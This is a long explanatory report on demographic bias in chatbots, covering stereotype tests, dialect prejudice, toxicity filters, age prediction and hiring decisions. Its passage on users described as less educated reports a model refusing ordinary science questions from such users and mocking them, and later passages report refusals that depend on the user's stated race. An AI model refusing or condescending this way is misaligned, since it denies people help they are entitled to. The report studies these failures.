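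The comparison is good evidence that something OpenAI did between the two versions reduced stereotypes, because the requests, names and judge were the same for both. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, since Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that other measures taken at this stage may have contributed. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have had to train a model without those measures. It would also have had to train versions without particular rewards, such as those for avoiding prejudice, to find out which rewards mattered.

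Some of the improvement may be a by-product of making the answers better. Once the model can do the division, its answer doesn't need to mention infants or chromosomes, whoever is asking. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because stereotypes also declined in stories and poems, which have no correct answer. Reinforcement learning may also have made the answers more alike in general. If the finished model tells nearly the same story to everyone, the net rate will drop even if nobody rewarded it for fairness.

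The early versions had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so the 3- to 12-fold reduction does not include any effect that step had on bias. The researchers chose tasks that had shown bias, so the result may not hold for the other 48 tasks.

The measured improvement is also only as reliable as GPT-4o's judgments. OpenAI developed both GPT-4o and the models it judged, so GPT-4o may miss biases that it shares with them. If training teaches a model to avoid the stereotypes that GPT-4o recognises, the measured rate will fall even if subtler ones remain. Prejudice against dialect, for example, can survive post-training, and a test that changes only names would not detect it.

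### How far to trust the judge

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers recruited a varied group of people online and asked them much the same question as GPT-4o about answers to public requests. The gender check used 50 pairs of answers. For race, a panel drawn equally from the two groups being compared rated each pair. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean GPT-4o's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with people's average ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

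| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with people's ratings | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Black–White stereotypes | 0.76 | 74.0% |
| Asian–White stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Hispanic–White stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| More technical terminology | 0.67 | 76.0% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |

The gender results are therefore better supported than the Hispanic–White results. GPT-4o agreed well with people on gender, but on the Hispanic–White comparison it and the panel agreed on the direction less than half the time. That measure is crude, because many ratings were close to zero and could fall on either side by chance, but the correlation is also low. OpenAI reports that racial stereotypes were rarer than gender stereotypes in most domains, with travel an exception. The difference could be real, or GPT-4o could be worse at recognising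 racial stereotypes.

Other researchers have criticised using language models to evaluate their own output, because the models may rate it too highly. That is less of a concern here than in a comparison of different companies' models, because both answers in a pair came from the same model and any overrating would apply equally to both. Using the same model for both answers does not help with stereotypes that the judging model fails to detect.

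Eloundou and colleagues also note that they tested only English text, two genders and four racial groups, using names drawn largely from American sources, and did not test age or disability. They looked only at the first reply, so the effect on a whole conversation is unknown. A woman who gets classroom projects when she meant circuits may write back to say so and lose only a minute. But if ChatGPT simplifies its first explanation for her, she may not realise there was anything to correct.

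Outsiders can't check the results directly because the chats are private, but OpenAI published the system prompts that researchers need to repeat the test with custom instructions. Researchers can't reproduce memory exactly this way, and the rates were higher with memory.

### Equal access, but perhaps not equal tone

The net stereotype rate could miss a difference in manner that doesn't look like a stereotype in any single pair of answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in career advice. They sent 30 requests to a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 and to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each request began with a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", which gave one of eight combinations of age, sex and whether the user was born in the United States.

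Neither model refused any of its 240 requests, so the true refusal rate for each is probably below about 1.3%. Access to ordinary career advice therefore seems to have been equal.

The evidence of unequal tone is much weaker. The researchers counted hedges using a list of 18 words and phrases such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4 averaged 0.73 hedges when it advised young US-born men and 0.40 when it advised older US-born women. Llama's advice to older immigrant women was less positive in tone than its advice to young immigrant men.

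Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe the hedging figures as rates per 100 words. But every average they print is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that the figures are counts per answer, averaged over 30 answers. In that case, the young men received 22 hedges in 30 answers, and the older women received 12. Either way, the difference is less than one word per answer.

The differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities for each model, which makes 112 tests for hedging and positive tone alone. If the models treated everyone the same, we would still expect five or six of these tests to pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers print only the largest differences, and three of those passed. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they generated only one answer for each request and identity. They call the work exploratory and ask others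 to replicate it.

Stating an identity also differs from having a name stored in the chatbot's memory. A user who opens with "I am a younger professional" seems to be offering that fact as relevant and may reasonably get more cautious advice. A better test of tone would use stored names, generate many answers to each request, and ask people whether they notice the difference.

### Whether people recognise a stereotype

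Checking a model's verdicts against human judgments assumes that people are good at spotting stereotypes. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, a study of agents, which are programs that use a language model to make choices and carry out tasks.

GPT-5.4 played characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters in each group. All the characters faced the same everyday choice, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The measure of bias was the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose a given option. If 15 of the 20 characters in one group called the nurse, 5 in another did, and the remaining groups fell in between, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

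The researchers tried 804 combinations of an activity and a trait and found 506 cases of bias. These figures don't show how common bias is, because when a scenario showed no significant gap, the software could write up to three new ones. With four attempts at a 5% threshold, up to about 19% of the combinations, or roughly 150, could have shown a significant gap by chance if there were no bias, so most of the 506 are probably real.

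In 20 scenarios that offered a choice between formal and informal channels, White, Black and Asian characters chose the formal one 57.4% of the time. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose it 39.9% of the time. For example, they would text a childcare provider to hold a place instead of booking through the centre's website. If an agent made the same assumption about a real user, she might miss an official deadline without knowing that the agent had chosen an informal channel for her.

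The experiment didn't test that, because the agents were playing characters rather than serving users. A model also generated each character's background and preferences, so the stereotype could have entered at that step rather than when the agent made its choice.

The researchers then showed 500 American adults pairs of these cases and asked which deserved priority for a bias review. Across 8,010 choices, people favoured cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and those in which every character in a group had chosen the same option, while giving less weight to the size of the gap.

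Their explanations often relied on their own stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another found it realistic. Alexander and colleagues conclude that people may not question familiar stereotypes because they believe them.

In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o's verdicts had a correlation of 0.86 with the average opinion of a crowd, so if most of the crowd finds a stereotype plausible, GPT-4o will probably not flag it. As with BlenderBot 3's reviewers, the majority may outvote the people a stereotype offends. A company could report those people's ratings separately.

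### What OpenAI still reports

Eloundou and colleagues said in 2024 that OpenAI had added internal tests as a result of their work. A version of the test later appeared in the company's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 describes a short conversation in which the user gives a name, the model greets the user, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o still acts as judge. The test covers only gender and uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini.

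Because OpenAI considers these requests about ten times harder than ordinary ones, it divides the score by ten:

| Model | Published score | Score before division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

Lower scores are better on this test. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the two models in between, so there was no clear progress across the four successive models.

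Even after the division, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to a rate of about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% ceiling that OpenAI reported for random requests in 2024. This does not mean that stereotyping has become ten times more common, because the new test puts the name in the conversation, immediately before the request, and its requests may be much more than ten times as likely as ordinary ones to bring out bias. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often users receive stereotyped answers.

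The test could also miss a different bias in a newer model, because its requests are the ones on which a 2024 model did badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes the same test and charts the results without commenting on how the models did.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no heading for bias. OpenAI may still be running the test, and the results could appear under another heading. If the company stopped publishing them, outside researchers could still run the custom-instructions version, but they would have no comparable way to track stereotyping that occurs through memory.

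## Dialect and schooling: prejudice that training misses and filters that misfire

OpenAI's test changed users' names but not the wording of their requests, yet people's writing often reveals more about them than their names do. More than 30 million people speak African American English, a dialect with consistent rules. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, because "be" marks a habit.

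### The matched test

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a language model a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and measured how likely it was to complete "a person who says this tends to be" with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They then repeated the test with the same tweet in standard English. Neither version mentions race, so any difference in the probabilities comes from the dialect.

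The researchers used 2,019 such pairs and twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which they included because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things. The adjectives that three of the older models linked most strongly to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans in a 1933 study had also chosen to describe African Americans.

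When asked to match speakers to occupations, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they associated most with the dialect, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

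No real trial would look like this, so the percentages can't be used to predict court decisions, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a tendency to penalise any departure from standard English could not adequately explain the results.

### What human feedback left in place

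Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had additionally trained on human feedback. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt openly mentioned African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The gap between the two averages therefore grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1.

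The researchers' explanation is that developers look for open racism and remove it. They filter it from the training text and reward better answers, but the common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This comparison used only one pair of models. The researchers tested more models to study the effect of size, and found that larger ones processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

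### Retests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026 by asking them yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English. The probability fell by 0.774 on average, so a model that called 90% of the standard versions professional would call only about 13% of the dialect versions professional. All 19 also rated the dialect's speakers as less hireable, by an average of 0.305.

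Names had the opposite effect in a separate experiment, where every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, since anyone can compare how a model rates names like Lakisha and Emily. The same models still tended to rate people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

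The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by systematically adding features of the dialect. The gap in "professional" ratings may partly reflect a convention about formal writing that many people would also apply. That convention is a weaker excuse for the gap in hireability, or for all 19 models rating the dialect versions as angrier.

Comparing people directly can increase a model's dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate paired tweets on twelve traits. The rating gaps were generally larger when a model saw both versions together than when it saw one at a time. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. This matters most for software that ranks applicants, since a chatbot normally sees one user at a time.

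The researchers also trained a small Llama model to give each dialect tweet the scores it had given the standard version. The gap then shrank for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but widened for eight of the twelve when it compared them side by side.

Naming the dialect increased the bias of two of the three models in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) also found that naming the dialect increased bias, this time with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of African Americans as a group without teaching them anything similar about dialects.

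### Worse help for the same request

These experiments measure judgements about people, but chatbot users mostly want help. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared models' answers to reasoning problems written in both dialects. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's (represented by GPT-5.5 and its smaller version), did worse on the African American English versions.

Yang looked for the cause of the accuracy gap at each stage of a model's construction. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces. The tokenizer might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three, and the dialect texts needed about seven extra pieces per 100 words. Yang then made nine models read letter by letter, which removes this disadvantage. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the tokenizer can't be the main cause.

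Training also contributes to the gap. Yang calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. Two versions of the same problem produced less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English. A developer who fixes only one stage will therefore probably leave much of the gap in place.

The loss also affects agents that carry out tasks. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that dialect wording lowered the performance of email agents on three benchmarks, even when the agents had retrieved the right message. The researchers deliberately tested a worst case, with as many dialect features as speakers are known to use, so the loss should be smaller for ordinary requests.

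A chatbot can also change a user's dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Someone using a chatbot to draft a text to a cousin in African American English would have to change such wording back.

### Users described as less educated

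*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested how information about a user's schooling, English and country affects a model's answers. The researchers put a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of them from school science. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, who came from a Russian village, had little schooling and wrote in imperfect English.

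In one experiment, the biographies differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

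Claude did about as well for the educated Iranian as for the educated American, but its score fell by more than 20 points when the user was both Iranian and had little schooling. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so its results are better evidence of how easily extra text distracted it than of prejudice.

Refusals followed a similar pattern. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when no biography was given. It declined to tell Alexei when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. It told another user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses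 to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users.

The experimental set-up may explain some of this. In a few answers, Claude refers to "my village", as if it were playing the person in the biography. The researchers concede that the biographies, most of them written by a language model, are caricatures. But role-play doesn't explain the refusals in which Claude cites the user's background, and Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users.

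The researchers suspect that the model learned from human feedback to avoid misinforming people who seemed unlikely to understand. Few laws protect people from unequal treatment for lack of schooling, but many protect them from discrimination based on national origin, and imperfect English is a proxy for national origin.

### AI tutors in 2026

All three of those models are now old. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) tested five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Another model played the student. In the main experiment, the simulated student's instructions stayed the same, and only the tutor received a statement about the student's background, such as whether English was the student's first language. A judging model scored whether the tutor spotted mistakes, broke problems into steps, suggested something the student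 could do next, corrected tactfully and avoided giving away the answer.

For each question, the researchers compared the scores under two descriptions of the student. They ranked the differences by size and added up the ranks on each side:

r = (ranks favouring group A − ranks favouring group B) / (sum of all ranks)

Suppose four questions produce differences, ranked from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest). If the differences ranked 1, 2 and 4 favour native speakers and the one ranked 3 favours other students, r is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. The researchers treat an r of 0.1 as large enough to matter.

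First language and immigration produced the largest gaps, mainly in physics. The first-language gap averaged 0.281 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. More capable tutors were not reliably fairer. The small Llama 3.1 8B exceeded 0.1 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and trait, though it reacted strongly in physics when a name was the only clue.

Training a model specifically to teach reduced bias on some measures and increased it on others. Developers made TutorRL-7B by training the general model Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for good tutoring. In physics, the gap in tactful correction fell from 0.294 to 0.163, but the gap in spotting mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The first-language gap grew in all three subjects, and in mathematics it roughly doubled, from 0.069 to 0.144.

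These averages ignore the sign of r, so they show that tutors taught the groups differently but not which group they taught better. Ignoring the sign also means that even an unbiased tutor would average above zero. If only 50 questions produced a difference, chance alone would give an average a little over 0.1. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, so its figure is less reliable than DeepSeek's, which is based on up to 500. No real pupils took part, so it is unknown whether such differences affect what children learn.

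### How filters came to flag a dialect

Some measures meant to protect minorities have made chatbots less useful to them. Maarten Sap and colleagues, among others, showed in 2019 that toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive a text is, disproportionately flag African American English. Unlike a keyword blocklist, which matches only forbidden strings, a classifier can also react to grammar.

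The classifier learns from messages that human raters have labelled. Raters who don't know the dialect may mark friendly teasing as abuse. The classifier then learns to associate the words and grammar of the teasing with abuse, and will flag harmless messages that share them.

Developers have used such classifiers and their data to make models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several of these techniques with automatic measures and human raters. The treated models wrote worse text when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority group. The researchers traced this to accidental correlations in the toxicity data. If dialect and mentions of minority groups often appear in messages labelled toxic, a model trained to avoid toxicity also learns to avoid them.

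The same error can occur before training starts. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that developers' filters disproportionately discard text written by or about minorities. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. With so few examples, a model has little chance to learn the dialect well.

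Replacing an old classifier with a modern language model does not solve the problem. In Törnberg's test, 18 of the 19 models were more likely to call a message toxic when it was written in African American English.

### One threshold, two false-alarm rates

A filter can apply the same rule to everyone and still block one group far more often. Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks everything that scores 0.5 or more. Among 1,000 harmless messages in standard English, 900 score below 0.3, 80 score from 0.3 to just under 0.5, 15 score from 0.5 to just under 0.7, and 5 score 0.7 or more. The filter blocks the 20 messages in the top two ranges, a false-alarm rate of 2%.

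Now suppose that writing the same messages in African American English adds 0.2 to every score. The filter will then block the 100 messages (10%) that would have scored at least 0.3 in standard English. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 33% chance of at least one block in standard English and an 88% chance in African American English.

The operator may never notice the higher false-alarm rate for the dialect. If one message in 20 is in the dialect, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%, which is close to the 2% for standard English.

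Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the rates to 0.5% and 2%, but it would let through more real abuse. Setting a higher threshold for the dialect alone would equalise the false alarm rates, but the software would have to guess who is writing in the dialect, and abuse written in it would pass more easily. Having speakers of the dialect label the training messages would be better, because it would remove the extra 0.2 at its source.

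### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A model can also refuse a request because of something the user has mentioned about himself. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had simulated users tell ChatGPT which American football team they supported before making sensitive requests. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often. It refused them more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans by 5% for censored information, 7% for right-leaning political requests and 10% for left-leaning ones.

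One of the league's 32 teams had to come last, but the Chargers did so in every category of request. The more conservative a team's supporters are, the more closely ChatGPT's refusals to them tended to resemble its refusals to declared conservatives, though the correlation was moderate. The model seems to have used a user's team as a proxy for their politics.

Haq and Saldías tested race and dialect separately. They asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

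Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the Black user than for the White one, although their requests differed by only one word. African American English had no comparable effect. Counting only evasive replies, Gemma failed to complete 116 of the openings when the instruction was in the dialect and 95 when it was in standard English, compared with 630 when the user said he was Black.

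Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training that reacts to explicit words about identity but not to dialect. But only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Since the prompts were unfinished sentences, many of these replies look more like confusion than caution. Whatever its cause, the gap between the Black and White users is unequal service, because a user who has to ask again loses time.

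The finding about dialect is less certain because each dialect appeared in a single fixed instruction, and Gemma may have responded to that particular wording. The earlier test of career advice found no refusals, so unequal refusals may be mostly limited to sensitive subjects or awkward requests. Dialect is harder for an operator to remove from a request than a stated identity, because it runs through the whole message.

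### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI also deliberately treats users differently based on their estimated age. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that the company began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. If the system estimates that a user is under 18, it adds protections that reduce their exposure to inappropriate content.

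OpenAI had announced the plan after lawsuits and news reports linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification* quotes the company's other argument, that identifying minors lets it "treat adults like adults" instead of restricting everyone.

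Treating users differently by age is easy to defend here, as it is with doses of medicine, but the system has only a guess at each user's age. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the system catches 90% of them but mistakes 3% of adults for minors. It will restrict 90,000 minors and 27,000 adults, so nearly a quarter of the people in the teen version will be adults. The other 10,000 minors will keep the adult version. A more lenient setting would restrict fewer adults but miss more minors.

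TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, and YouTube's similar system had already wrongly flagged many adults as minors. If ChatGPT's age prediction depends partly on how people write, it might misjudge adults with little schooling or limited English more often. OpenAI could check this by comparing error rates among adults who later prove their age, though this would miss those who never do.

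Adults misjudged to be minors can restore full access through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the image within seven days and that OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. Where verification is available, adults can verify their age in advance, and OpenAI then stops predicting it.

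OpenAI acknowledged that the system is "a privacy compromise for adults". The burden is greater for people who lack identity documents or are unwilling to send a stranger their face. The remedy also corrects only the error of treating adults as teenagers, because a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to report it. Still, a misjudged adult can see in the settings that the restrictions are on and have them lifted, whereas a user whose dialect sets off a toxicity classifier may never learn why the chatbot changed the subject.

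## Instructions to ignore identity, and two stronger controls

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still tell it to ignore who the user is. Wang and colleagues found that such an instruction can make the model overlook differences that matter. Whether it also stops irrelevant differences from affecting the model's answers is a separate question.

Most of the evidence concerns third-person fairness because it comes from decisions about people, such as whether to interview a job applicant. But someone who applies for a job or a flat through a chatbot is both its user and the person it assesses, and she receives any unfair decision in the same conversation.

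### Telling a model that discrimination is illegal

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model propose decisions that someone might ask a chatbot to make, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer, and kept 70 of them. Each decision was written as a paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, and worded so that "yes" was the good outcome for that person. Combining the 70 decisions with nine ages, five races and three genders gave 9,450 questions. In another version, names and pronouns replaced stated race and gender.

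The researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference in log odds between that group and a 60-year-old white man. If the white man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means that the other person has a 73% chance. If he has a 95% chance, the same score gives the other person a 98% chance. Subtracting the percentages would make the bias in the second case look trivial, only because a 95% chance has little room to rise.

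With no instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial gaps were smaller when only a name suggested the person's race. The researchers then added various instructions to the questions:

- **Illegal to discriminate** said that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as disfavouring them, and warned of legal consequences.
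- **Ignore demographics** said that the profile included personal characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if someone had removed them.
- **Really don't discriminate** said that it was "really important" that these characteristics have no influence, with one, two or four uses of "really".
- Others rejected affirmative action, asked for an unbiased answer, or asked the model to think aloud about avoiding bias before it decided.

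The first two instructions, and a combination of them, worked best and often brought the score close to zero. "Illegal to discriminate" and "Ignore demographics" each left an average score of about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%. Several of the others reduced the score more moderately.

A model that output "yes" for everybody would also score zero, so the researchers checked how much each instruction changed the decisions. With the two best instructions, the new decisions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model was still distinguishing strong applications from weak ones.

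Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions in different styles. Emotional wording increased the bias and a formal bulleted list reduced it, and the scores varied about as much between styles as between instructions. This is a concern for anyone relying on an instruction, because real requests come in many styles. The researchers tested only short profiles and warned that résumés or longer conversations might give different results.

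### The same instruction with a real careers page

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran that test. They gave models about 120 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against bias, one of which closely copied "Illegal to discriminate". In the realistic version, the request also named the employer and quoted its careers page, which for Meta meant several hundred words about company values such as moving fast.

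With the copied instruction, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most 1.8 percentage points in each of seven models in the simple version. With Meta's text added, they differed by 1.8 to 10.8 points. The models favoured Black candidates, although the instruction expressly forbade this. They also favoured women, usually by less. Three commercial models still showed both preferences after the researchers deleted Meta's passages about diversity.

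Nobody has established why a careers page has this effect, but part of the reason may be that the simple test was too easy for candidates to pass. The four open models in it accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little opportunity to discriminate. Results from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation. It accepted about half the candidates in the realistic version and had a racial gap of about 8 points. When the researchers asked it to reason briefly before answering, it accepted 87% and the gap almost disappeared. When they then told it to accept only candidates in the top 10%, it accepted 47% and the gap returned to about 7 points.

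Averaged over the four instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 1.9 points to 11.6. The ceiling does not explain all of this growth. Converting the interview rates to log odds, as Tamkin and colleagues did, allows for the ceiling, and the gap still grows from about 0.17 to 0.49. An operator testing a chatbot for this kind of bias should therefore use borderline cases and the full text the chatbot will receive once deployed.

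Reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent identity changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, calling her government experience "transferable", but counted the same experience against the candidate when the name was Todd Baker. Each explanation seems plausible on its own, and an employer who receives one application from each person has no second explanation to compare it with.

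Every request in this study contained an instruction, so the results show how much bias remained but not how much the instruction reduced it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with and without an instruction, using Japanese-format résumés and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction, the models rated candidates with women's names 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than the same candidates with men's names. When told to disregard name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name, they still showed a gap of 0.14, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. The gap is small, and the researchers tried only one wording, though it was about as explicit as an instruction can be.

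### A bias that changes direction

An operator cannot simply compensate for the bias, because its direction varies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared fourteen models and found that the only one from 2023 favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, but that the bias reversed in later generations. Tamkin and colleagues had suggested that a reversal might happen if developers train a model on many examples that counter racism and sexism, and it learns to favour the groups in those examples everywhere.

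Bias can also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%, even when the prompt described the model as a senior recruiter with fairness training. Only some of the gap came from names, titles and pronouns, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". The models were mostly old or small. Still, a bias of this kind could cost a woman money if she asks a chatbot what salary to request, even if the same chatbot would be slightly more likely to recommend her for an interview.

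### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks's alternative was to remove the information about race and gender while the model is working. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. These lists can be treated as points in space. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in that space, so that moving along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. The method finds the directions for race and gender and gives every activation the same neutral position along them:

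1. Run profiles that differ in apparent race through the model, and average the activations separately for Black and White people. The researchers took these profiles from Tamkin and colleagues' set.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that number usually varies. Scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Find where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
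4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation *v* to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction, so v·u − b is its distance from neutral. The formula subtracts that distance and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every token and in every layer.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, *u* is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 4 and 8 along *u*, so that *b* is 6. A résumé under the name Lakisha produces the activation (5, 5). Its position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5, or 7, which is 1 too high, so the edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (4.4, 4.2). The same résumé under the name Emily produces (3.2, 2.6), whose position is 4. That is 2 too low, so the edit adds (1.2, 1.6), which also gives (4.4, 4.2). The later layers therefore receive the same activation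 for both names. In a real model, the names would also affect the activation in other ways, so the match would not be perfect.

The table gives the results with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge.

| Model | Gap in simple test | Gap with Meta's text | Gap after edit | Change in overall interview rate | Change in MMLU score |
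|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | +13.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | +3.6 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −6.8 | −0.1 |

The edit worked far better than the instructions alone. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Those figures are averages over the instructions, and individual results could be worse. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still selected women for interviews at a rate 5.4 points higher than men.

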